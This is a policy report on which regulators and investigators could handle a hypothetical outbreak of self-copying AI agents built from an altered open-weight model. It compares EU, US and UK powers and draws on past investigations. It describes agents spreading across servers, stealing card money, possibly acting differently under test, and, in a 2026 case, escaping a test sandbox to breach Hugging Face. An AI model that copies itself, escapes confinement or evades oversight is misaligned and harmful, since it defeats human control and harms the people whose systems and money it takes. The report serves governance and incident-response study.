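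This dispute would not affect the example outbreak, because the developer had already published the original model. It could matter a great deal if an outbreak began with an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory. The developer would then be easy to identify and would have the best records, but could argue that the AI Office had no right to them.

### What American regulators can do

Under California's SB 53, AI incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office also coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes and houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so it could receive reports of both AI failures and cyberattacks. It can pass an incident report to other state agencies or the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't authorise it to order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

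The attorney general can sue a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident and failing to follow the safety framework that the developer must publish. The framework must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally evades human oversight. The attorney general could therefore sue over how a developer ran a test if it broke a promise about testing, but would find it harder to sue a developer that had promised little.

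New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, will similarly divide the work between the office that receives the reports and the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois appears to have gone further on one point by requiring audits from independent firms.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest thing to a federal AI regulator with the power to compel companies to cooperate. It can demand documents and testimony, and a court can enforce those demands. It already has an inquiry open into several AI companies. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

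After an outbreak, the FTC could call a company's claims deceptive if it had told customers that its tests were sealed off when they weren't. The FTC has called companies' poor protection of customer data unfair, and it could say the same of careless testing that let agents out to steal from people's bank cards.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. But its settlements can last 20 years, require regular outside audits and lead to large fines if the company breaks them. They can also require the company to delete its models. In 2021 a settlement made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete the facial-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures.

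Federal law had not displaced any of these state laws by early December 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the administration has so far tried an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC policy statement, none of which is a statute. The FTC argues in its proposal that federal rules override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replies that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

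The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, could change this. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in November one of the bill's two sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws survive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which a technology trade group argued that differing state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. A Utah legislator objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because three years "is a lifetime in AI".

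The table compares the bodies that could demand something from a developer with the two institutes that could not.

| Body | What it can demand | What it can do to a developer | Main limit in an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission and AI Office | Information and access to models | Require safeguards or withdrawal; fine up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Needs a provider |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Fines reach only large developers of frontier models |
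| New York's AI office and attorney general | Incident reports and safety disclosures | Sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts in January 2027; same kind of developer |
| FTC | Documents and testimony | Seek orders for audits, changed practices or deletion of a model | Needs deception or injury to consumers |
| Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISSI | Nothing | Publish findings and advise | Need cooperation for any model that is not public |

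### What AI safety institutes can do

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. No law lets either of them inspect a company or order it to make changes. Developers give them access to unreleased models by agreement. CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, provided for tests before and after release.

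If a developer refused access, an institute could test whatever version the public can use, publish the refusal, or take the matter to ministers or the White House. Other parts of the government might then put pressure on the developer. The FTC can demand records. After the export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic worked with officials to review its guardrails. In Britain, ministers would probably have to rely on persuasion or a new law.

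An open-weight model removes part of this problem. In 2025 the US institute, then called CAISI, downloaded the weights of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them. In the example outbreak, either institute could download the original model the same way, but it would have to get the altered version from someone who had copied a disk containing it, such as a hosting company or the police.

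The institute could then try to reproduce the behaviour:

1. Build a sealed network of test machines with the same tools, scripts and kinds of account that the copies had on the real servers.

2. Run the altered model there, with the notes that responders recovered, and record whether it copies itself or tries to steal money.

3. Replace the altered model with the original and repeat the runs.

4. Change one thing at a time, such as the instructions, the notes or the access to money, and see which changes stop the copying.

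If, for example, the altered model copied itself in 40 runs out of 100 and the original in 2, the alteration would be the most likely cause. If both copied themselves in 40, investigators would look harder at the instructions and the original training. Real self-copying can be much rarer than in this invented example. If a model copies itself once in every 1,000 runs, the institute needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

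A failed attempt would not prove much either. The copies have changed their notes for weeks while dealing with real banks and servers, which a test network can imitate only roughly. Agents may also behave differently if they realize they are being tested.

The results could help contain the outbreak as well as find its cause. An institute might discover which servers the copies tend to use, what they do when an account closes, or whether a particular message makes them stop. CISA could turn that into advice for hosting companies, and the police could use it to plan a takedown.

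Institutes are less prepared to send people to the scene. Raunak and Cihon note that, under the government's AI Action Plan, NIST and its industry partners are to include AI in the equipment of incident-response teams, such as the "fly-away kits" that responders carry to a site. But the work they planned in May was guidance for other people's response teams. An institute could advise those teams by telephone and might lend them a specialist.

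### Which causes can this route examine?

An AI investigation could follow a failure back through the decisions that produced the model. The table lists five places to look.

| Possible cause | What investigators would check | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Whether training scored agents only on results, so that seizing extra computers or avoiding shutdown paid off | Scoring rules and samples of training runs |
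| Evaluation set-up | Whether a test had a route to the internet, and what the agents had been told about it | Network settings, instructions and logs |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and monitoring worked, and whether anyone had turned them off | Safety tests and ignored alerts |
| Release decision | Whether the company had tested what the model would do with its refusals removed | Tests before release and approval papers |
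| Company governance | Whether staff had raised concerns, and who could have stopped the work | Emails, minutes and interviews |

Several of these can combine. In the Anthropic tests that reached real systems, a governance problem (a misunderstanding with a testing partner) caused a fault in the evaluation set-up (an open internet connection). A model trained to keep trying after every setback would make both mistakes more dangerous.

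Police could get many of the same records with a search warrant, but they would read them for evidence of what someone knew or intended. A regulator could treat a badly designed reward as a fault even if everyone involved had meant well. Article 92 lets the AI Office discuss a provider's internal testing and safeguards before requesting access to a model. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff.

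Finding the cause could still be difficult. According to *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, models depend on data and outside services in complicated ways, and the same fault may not appear again when investigators rerun the system. The institute recommends judging an AI system by how well people can observe and control it. It calls the worst combination, in which they can do neither, an "unmanaged situation", and the example outbreak would start in one.

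The Japanese guide also warns that many AI incidents are first detected as cybersecurity incidents, and that responders realise only later that AI was involved. An AI regulator may therefore hear about an outbreak only after other agencies have wiped some of the disks.

### When nobody is responsible for the model

Regulators can use most of their powers only against a company, so they may have no provider to act against when the model is open-weight. The original maker no longer controls the copies, and the person who altered them may be unknown or have no duties as a provider.

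Under EU rules, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one "only in exceptional circumstances" (European Commission, *General FAQ*), when the change takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), describes this figure as an indication and not the only possible test. It adds that the guidelines don't settle whether a series of small changes counts if together they exceed a third.

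The retraining in the example outbreak would fall far below this line. If the model has 30 billion parameters and took about 5.4 × 10^24 operations to train, the line is a third of that, or 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Retraining the model on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals would take around 1.8 × 10^18. The stranger would have to use a million times as much computation before the guidelines normally treated him as the provider.

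If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took, the limit is instead fixed at a third of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The stranger would be well below these limits too.

That leaves the original maker, which has few duties for a model of this size. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language. The example model is above that line but below the systemic-risk threshold, and only providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the danger of losing control. Its maker would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, neither of which has much to do with an outbreak. The Commission could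 designate the model as a systemic risk after the outbreak, but the new duties would fall on a company that cannot reach the copies.

The maker may not be the provider. If the maker has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the provider is whoever builds the model into a product and puts that product on the EU market. The copies in the example outbreak are not a product and nobody is selling them, so an outbreak on EU servers could have no provider in the legal sense.

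Civil liability has a similar gap. The EU shelved its plan for AI liability rules, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says it is unclear who would be responsible if a model hacked a website after a company had sold it. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori told Soares that this raises the question of whether that defence is enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company had done to prevent the loss of control. A company that deliberately published its model's weights could hardly argue that they had left against its will, though it could argue that someone else had made them dangerous.

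American law would not fill the gap. The example model is also too small for the California and New York laws to cover its maker. The FTC has no size threshold, and people whose cards were stolen have clearly been injured. But the agency would have to show that publishing the original weights was itself unfair, even though many businesses and researchers benefit from them.

### The example outbreak as an AI failure

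Suppose a researcher recognises the model on one of the servers, and officials in Brussels decide to treat the outbreak as an AI failure. The AI Office could identify the model's original maker within days and send it a request for information. The maker might answer truthfully that it published the weights in the spring, that thousands of people have downloaded them and that it does not know who altered this version.

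If the Commission then had the model withdrawn, the developer would take down its official download page. The copies on the 2,000 servers would keep running, because each machine already has what it needs. Other websites could still offer the file, and anyone who had saved it could launch more copies. Withdrawal would have more effect on a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer could switch it off.

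The AI Office could not go into the servers itself. Article 75a allows it to enter the premises of an "operator", a category that includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A hosting company that rented out a server without knowing what would run on it probably isn't an operator, and neither is a business whose server the copies hijacked. The person who launched the copies may count as a deployer, but nobody knows who that is. Even if there were an operator to inspect, the officials would be looking for breaches of the Act, and they have no on-call team to isolate a few hundred servers.

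National authorities would run into the same problem if they asked for help with an AI product that the AI Office supervises. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, they must name the provider or deployer they suspect in their request. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. If the outbreak doubled every month, it would grow from 2,000 servers to 32,000 by that deadline.

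Hosting companies, response teams and the police would have to do the urgent work. An AI institute could help them by studying an altered file, but only if somebody had saved one along with the notes written by the agent's copies. Information might not get back to those responders easily, because anything the AI Office collects under Article 75a is only for enforcing the AI Act.

Treating the outbreak as an AI failure would be much more useful if it turned out to have started in a company's test. The AI Office could ask for the logs and instructions, and a court could settle any dispute over the testing exemption later. In the United States, CAISI could ask for the same material under its agreements, and the FTC could demand it. The company might also know how its agents communicate and how to stop them.

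### Can only this route prevent the next outbreak?

Supporters of an AI-led response can reply that the missing provider matters less for preventing future outbreaks. If the original training had given the model a tendency to collect servers, everyone who downloaded it would have a model with the same tendency. Jailing the person who launched one population would not change that, and neither would patching the machines it had entered. On this view, only an agency that can change how companies train, test and release models can prevent another outbreak of the same kind.

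Pandit thinks withdrawal matters less than which powers could stop similar incidents in future, because a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He suggests that regulators clarify what they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. For open-weight models, an obvious equivalent would be to make developers test how a model behaves with its refusals removed before they publish the weights, since they can't take them back afterwards.

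OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reassess their risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. Meta, which has published many open-weight models, did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). In the same article, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI advises regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible for an office with 125 staff, but it would probably miss the maker of the model in the example outbreak.

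Organizations other than AI regulators could help prevent a repeat, because the copies also needed stolen cards, hosting companies that accepted them and servers with unpatched flaws. Banks and hosting companies could introduce better checks on new customers without knowing anything about training rewards, and those checks would make the next outbreak harder whichever model it used.

How much it could help to treat the outbreak as an AI failure depends on where the behaviour came from. If the original model hardly ever copied itself in an institute's tests and the altered one did so constantly, a new rule on how the original maker trains its models would achieve little, though a rule on releasing weights that are so easy to alter might still help. If the original behaved almost as badly, the case for regulating its maker would be strong. Even then, the present EU threshold would normally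 leave the next model of that size outside the systemic-risk rules.

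## Does the agency in charge change what is found?

An AI agent outbreak would leave the same servers, payments and logs whichever agency took charge, but agencies would start with different questions and might reach different conclusions about the cause. Social scientists have long argued that how people describe a problem affects who deals with it and what they do about it. There is less evidence that the description affects what investigators find. The most useful cases are a 1996 air crash and two hacking campaigns against the US government, in which much of the outcome depended on whether a second body was also investigating.

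The argument that the label matters has four steps:

1. The label implies a cause. "Botnet" implies a criminal.

2. The cause selects an agency. A criminal is a matter for the FBI.

3. The agency's mission selects the evidence. FBI agents want a suspect, so they follow the payments more closely than the model.

4. The evidence limits the remedies. Payment records can support an arrest, but not a change in how a company trains its models.

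The argument fails if any step fails. For example, the FBI could take the case and still send a copy of the model to CAISI on the first day.

### Where the argument comes from

The first and last steps come from research on framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of something and making them more noticeable. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its causes, judge who is to blame and suggest remedies. His example is American news coverage during the Cold War, which treated some foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and recommended US support for the other side.

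The facts a frame leaves out can matter as much as those it includes. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the safer option as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when they described it as letting 400 die. Entman also warns that readers do not always adopt the frame in a text. But once a term is widely accepted, people who use a different one may lose credibility. After a week of news about a "botnet", for example, an official who spoke of an "AI failure" might seem uninformed.

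The political scientist Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) bears on the second step. She argued that people in politics compete to explain a problem because the winning explanation decides who gets the blame and who gets the authority to fix it. She distinguished four kinds of cause, which the textbook section *Developing Causal Stories* calls accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. The last two columns of the table apply them to the example outbreak.

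| Cause | Meaning | In the example outbreak | Who would probably take charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Someone acted on purpose and wanted the result | A criminal ordered the copies to spread and steal | Police, or intelligence agencies if a state was involved |
| Mechanical | Someone wanted the result, but a machine or other people brought it about | A criminal launched the copies and has since left | Police, at least while they expect to find him |
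| Inadvertent | Someone acted on purpose but did not want the result | A stranger removed the model's refusals for fun | AI regulators, or police if they suspect recklessness |
| Accidental | Nobody chose the action or wanted the result | A rare fault that nobody could have foreseen | Cyber-defence agencies and hosting companies |

Nobody could tell these four apart in the first week of the example outbreak, so whoever chose a label would be guessing at the cause.

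Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied what happens once an institution takes charge of an issue. They call the public understanding of an issue its "policy image" and use "venue" for an institution with the authority to decide on it. Nuclear power is their best-known example. In the 1950s, most Americans associated it with cheap energy and progress, and a small group of officials and sympathetic members of Congress controlled it. As critics drew attention to its dangers, courts, state regulators and other congressional committees became involved, and they were more willing to restrict it. Baumgartner and Jones wrote in 1991 that a change of venue can lead to "dramatic reversals in policy outcomes" (quoted in Hudson, *Subsystem collapse*).

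Those reversals took years and concerned policy. An investigator looking for the cause of one event has less freedom than a committee deciding whether to build power stations, because the evidence rules out some answers.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state, and the audience accepts this. They called this process securitization. Leaders can then justify emergency measures that people would reject in ordinary politics. By this account, calling an outbreak an attack on the nation helps to justify secrecy and operations abroad.

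Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, apply the theory to computer networks. They argue that threats to networks and individuals matter politically because people connect them to the state, society, the nation and the economy. One hijacked server is a minor problem, but officials can present 2,000 of them as a threat to the banking system. Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, note that the subject ranges from crimes against individuals to attacks on whole economies.

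Hansen and Nissenbaum's main case is Estonia. In spring 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, floods of traffic disabled the websites of Estonian government bodies, banks and newspapers. Some officials and journalists called it a cyber war. An Estonian court later convicted and fined a 20-year-old student. The case shows how one campaign could support both a modest criminal case and talk of war, though the conviction does not rule out a role for the Russian state.

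Governments can also change what the labels cover. In March 2026 the White House made cybercrime a national-security priority, according to Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries*. An American official who called an outbreak a crime would therefore not keep it away from the national-security agencies.

None of these writers directly tested the third step, in which an agency's mission determines what evidence it collects. Psychologists have tested something similar on individuals.

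### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked whether a metaphor changes how people would deal with crime. They gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that crime was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

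The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and prisons, and reform, such as better schools or an inquiry into the causes. Students who had read about a beast proposed enforcement more often. Only 3 per cent said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics.

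The effect remained when the researchers changed only one word, calling crime either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city. It disappeared when people gave a synonym for one of those words before reading a report without it. The researchers concluded that the word affects people's answers only if it describes the problem.

In their experiment most like an investigation, participants chose one of four subjects to look into before advising the city: schools, the economy, the police or the prisons. People who had read about a beast chose the police or the prisons almost twice as often. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this to mean that an early metaphor affects how people understand everything they read afterwards. If that is right, the first label for an outbreak would matter more than a later one.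 But each group had only about 85 people, which is a small sample for such a conclusion.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers could not reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They followed up later experiments by the original pair, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which people chose from a list of measures. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and another text without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might reinforce either metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they also asked for people's preferences before showing them the text.

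The metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments. In the two that also measured people's views beforehand, people moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever word they had seen. The first three experiments had about 250 people each and could easily have missed a small effect, so Steen and colleagues ran a fourth with 1,026.

The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, disputed this result in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They found that people rated one item on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes, as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. When they recoded that answer, they found a small effect in the combined data from the critics' fourth experiment and a new one of their own. They then ran another experiment that left out neighbourhood watch and offered only two choices, more street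 patrols or better education.

| Experiment | People compared | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011: own suggestions, several metaphors | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011: own suggestions, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011: subject to investigate, metaphor first | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011: subject to investigate, metaphor last | 172 | 31% | 36% |
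| 2014: Steen and colleagues' largest | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015: patrols or education | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The recoding is weak evidence because the researchers did it after seeing the results. Their combined data pointed in the opposite direction under the old coding. The experiment with two choices is more convincing, since nobody disputes that street patrols count as enforcement. It suggests a real but small effect, with a gap of about 8 points compared with 18 in the first experiment.

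Political beliefs mattered far more than the metaphor. In the same two-choice experiment, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols. The 2011 paper had claimed that a metaphor could make a bigger difference than party.

These experiments cannot show how agencies behave. The participants had no expertise, read one paragraph and spent a few minutes on the task. Investigators work for months, argue with colleagues and receive new evidence, which should weaken the effect of a single word. The experiments also used the metaphors "beast" and "virus", whereas calling something a "botnet" is a technical claim that somebody can check.

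But agencies have something like the participants' party loyalties. An FBI agent's legal mandate, training and career all center on solving crimes, and they would still affect his work if everyone stopped saying "botnet". If the agency in charge changes what is found, its mandate is a more likely reason than the word people use for the outbreak. The experiments do support a narrower worry, that reading "fraud" at the top of a ticket could affect whether an abuse desk employee decides to keep the disks. A tired employee reading that ticket is not so different from a student reading about Addison.

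### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island about twelve minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. The Atlanta Olympics were due to open two days later, and more than 200 witnesses described a streak of light in the sky, so a bomb or a missile seemed quite possible.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for the causes of accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, had legal priority over every other agency in the investigation. But the FBI sent hundreds of agents and ran its own criminal inquiry under James Kallstrom, the head of its New York office. Divers and trawlers recovered more than 95 per cent of the aircraft, and investigators from both agencies examined it in the same hangar.

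The FBI and the safety board disagreed over the witnesses from the beginning. FBI agents did the interviews, and the board put off its own because the FBI and federal prosecutors wanted to control access. The board planned to discuss witness statements at a public hearing in December 1997, but dropped the subject after the FBI objected.

In August 1996 FBI chemists found traces of explosives on the wreckage, which at first also seemed to be evidence of a crime. Investigators later learned that police in St Louis had trained a bomb-sniffing dog on a TWA aircraft, probably the same one, a few weeks before the crash. The metal did not show the damage that a bomb or missile would have left.

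The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which had also sent agents, concluded in January 1997 that the cause was probably mechanical. Senator Charles Grassley, who held a hearing on the case in 1999, accused the FBI of trying to suppress that report. If he was right, the FBI's commitment to a criminal explanation was affecting what other investigators could see. But the ATF is also a law-enforcement agency, and it concluded fairly quickly that a crime was unlikely, so an agency's mission evidently doesn't determine its conclusion.

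In November 1997 the FBI announced that it had found no evidence of a criminal act and ended its active investigation. That answered the FBI's question but did not explain why the aircraft had exploded. The safety board continued until August 2000. It concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had exploded, most likely because a short circuit outside the tank had sent too much voltage through the fuel gauge wiring. It also criticised the design, because air-conditioning equipment beneath the tank heated the fuel and nothing made the vapour less flammable.

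The remedy followed from that finding. In December 1996, while the FBI was still looking for a crime, the board had already recommended measures against explosive vapour in fuel tanks. The board cannot make rules, so the Federal Aviation Administration had to decide whether to require them. In 2008 the agency required airlines and manufacturers to reduce the danger, usually by pumping nitrogen-enriched air into the tanks.

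So the FBI's suspicion of a crime made the safety inquiry slower and more difficult but did not change its conclusion. If the FBI had investigated alone, it would probably have ruled out a bomb and closed the case, and nobody would have been responsible for explaining the fuel tank.

Congress changed the priority rule in November 2000. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* still gives the safety board priority in most accident investigations. The FBI takes priority if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, notifies the board that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The board can still continue its own investigation.

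If a federal law-enforcement agency only suspects a crime and tells the board so, the board keeps its priority but must make sure that the evidence survives. Other agencies can take part in the board's investigations but have no say in its decision on the probable cause, and the agencies must promptly share what they learn. The board's regulations, as FindLaw reproduces them, also give it the first right of access to the wreckage.

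In the example outbreak, the stolen cards would probably meet a test like this on the first day, and the FBI would take priority, as it would have done over Flight 800. The rule is useful because it lets the safety inquiry continue after the criminal one starts, and nothing similar exists for AI.

### One kind of attack, two different inquiries

An attack's label does not seem to determine what investigators find. Officials blamed a foreign state for both the SolarWinds campaign of 2020 and an intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2023, but they examined Microsoft's part in the two attacks very differently.

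In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the air-safety board. Its members came from government agencies and technology companies, and Homeland Security's policy chief chaired it. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* notes that the board had no regulatory or enforcement powers. It also could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, so it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

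The president told the board to begin with SolarWinds, but it never reviewed the case. Its first two reports covered a flaw in Log4j, a common piece of software, and Lapsus$, a gang of mostly young hackers. ProPublica reports that Homeland Security considered a SolarWinds review unnecessary because others had already studied the attack closely.

They had not studied all of it in public. The hackers entered victims' networks through SolarWinds' software, then used a weakness in a Microsoft sign-in product to reach some victims' cloud accounts. ProPublica found that Microsoft had known about the weakness for years and had refused to fix it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the hack "the largest and most sophisticated attack the world has ever seen". That description drew attention to the attackers' skill and away from anything the victims' suppliers could have prevented.

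One regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, did look at a company's conduct. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds, claiming that the company had misled investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025. The commission's job is to protect investors, so it concentrated on what SolarWinds had told them, and the case did not cover Microsoft's sign-in product.

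In the second attack, in May and June 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the digital tokens that let people into their email. The group read messages belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). The victims included senior American and British officials (Uren, 2024).

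This time the board investigated, and it blamed Microsoft as well as China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how the company's management contributed to the attack. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the review's main conclusions: the intrusion was preventable, it succeeded through a "cascade" of avoidable errors, and Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board recommended changes to Microsoft's priorities, to the way cloud companies protect their keys and to the records they give customers.

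A criminal inquiry would have had little reason to examine the company so closely, because no American court was likely to try the hackers and careless management of a key is not a crime. An intelligence agency would have wanted to know what the Chinese hackers had read. The board's task was to explain what had gone wrong and recommend improvements, so it examined the company.

Robert Joyce served on the Cyber Safety Review Board while he was the NSA's director of cybersecurity. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) describes Microsoft's decision to give security a low priority as a root cause. He usually worked on foreign threats, but on the board he endorsed a finding about an American company, which fits the idea that an investigator's task matters more than his background.

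The findings had consequences even though the board could not enforce them. Smith told a congressional committee in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board raised. Joyce credits the company with a large effort to improve, including its Secure Future Initiative, a security programme. Microsoft had announced that programme in November 2023, before the board reported, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

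The two attacks are not perfectly comparable, because in 2023 the hackers got in with Microsoft's own key, whereas in SolarWinds they first came in through another company's product. But both attacks had the same label, so the label cannot explain the difference in what was found. A body whose task was to find the cause took up only one of them.

The review board no longer exists. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members, along with those of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, and never reported on it.

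The absence of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was noticeable during the outages of November 2026. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, points out that Microsoft blamed a configuration problem for its own outage, while the Transportation Secretary blamed a router for the one that stopped flights. Both explanations may be right, but Rosenzweig objects that they came from the organisations that had failed, with no independent body to check them. If an AI company's agents started an outbreak, there would likewise be no independent body to check the company's explanation.

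Senator Ed Markey proposed a replacement for AI cases in September 2026. His bill would create a federal board to investigate attacks in which AI played a leading part, as well as oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

### Would the facts win anyway?

A sceptic could still doubt that the first label matters much, because investigators can revise it as evidence comes in, and agencies have good reasons to avoid being publicly wrong. The FBI suspected a bomb on Flight 800, but investigators found that a fuel tank had exploded. American officials suspected Iraq of the 1998 intrusions, which were later traced to teenagers.

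Political pressure can also affect whether an inquiry takes place. In July 2023 Senator Ron Wyden asked for a review of Microsoft's part in the email intrusion, and Homeland Security announced one the following month. The department had also been able to decide against reviewing SolarWinds, an attack in which it was itself a victim. There is no evidence that it decided against a review for that reason, but an outside body might have chosen differently. On this view, who decides whether to hold an inquiry matters more than who names the event.

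Labels can be a result of that struggle as well as a cause. An agency that wants money, staff or influence has a reason to describe an event as its own kind of work, and one that is short of staff has a reason to call it another agency's problem. Stone expected this kind of competition, and Baumgartner and Jones described how campaigners look for a sympathetic institution and then present their issue in terms that suit it. Officials already disagree about who should handle AI. Geller (2026) reports in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security. If the FBI were put in charge of an outbreak because it had won an argument in the White House, calling the outbreak a crime would be a result of that decision rather than the reason for it.

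The sceptic is right about the label. It is easy to change, and the beast-or-virus experiments suggest that a word alone has a small effect. An agency's powers and habits are harder to change, and they could influence what it finds regardless of how it came to be in charge.

Investigators had favourable conditions for correcting the first suspicion about Flight 800. Salvage crews recovered nearly the whole aircraft, and investigators kept it for years, so the safety board could re-examine the tank long after the FBI had finished with the wreckage. The board also had its own legal authority and staff, and a duty to publish. There was no equivalent public inquiry into Microsoft's part in the SolarWinds attack, and most people learned about the ignored weakness from journalists three and a half years after the attack came to light.

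The example outbreak would begin with worse conditions than either, because hosting companies might wipe most of the disks within days. If an AI institute joined the case three months later, it might have no early version of the model's instructions to study. Changing the outbreak's label would not recover the lost evidence, so a fuller inquiry would have to rely on whatever the first agency had chosen to save.

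That agency could also finish its work honestly and leave the main question open. After a year of tracing cards and login addresses, the FBI might announce that it had found nobody in control of the copies. That would be true and useful, as it was in November 1997, but no other American agency would then have a duty to find out why the copies had spread.

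## Who took up the AI agent incidents of 2026?

State attorneys general, members of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) led the best-known American inquiries into the AI agent incidents of 2026. They relied mainly on consumer-protection law and letters asking for documents. Most published explanations of why the agents misbehaved came from the companies that built them. Those companies could at least recognise their own agents, which nobody could do in the example outbreak.

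### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a set of computers that should have had no route to the internet, and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking.

The sandbox had one indirect connection to the outside, through a service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents exploited that service and reached the internet on 8 July. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these to break into part of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories.

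Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, shut it down and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. The model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one with no restrictions.

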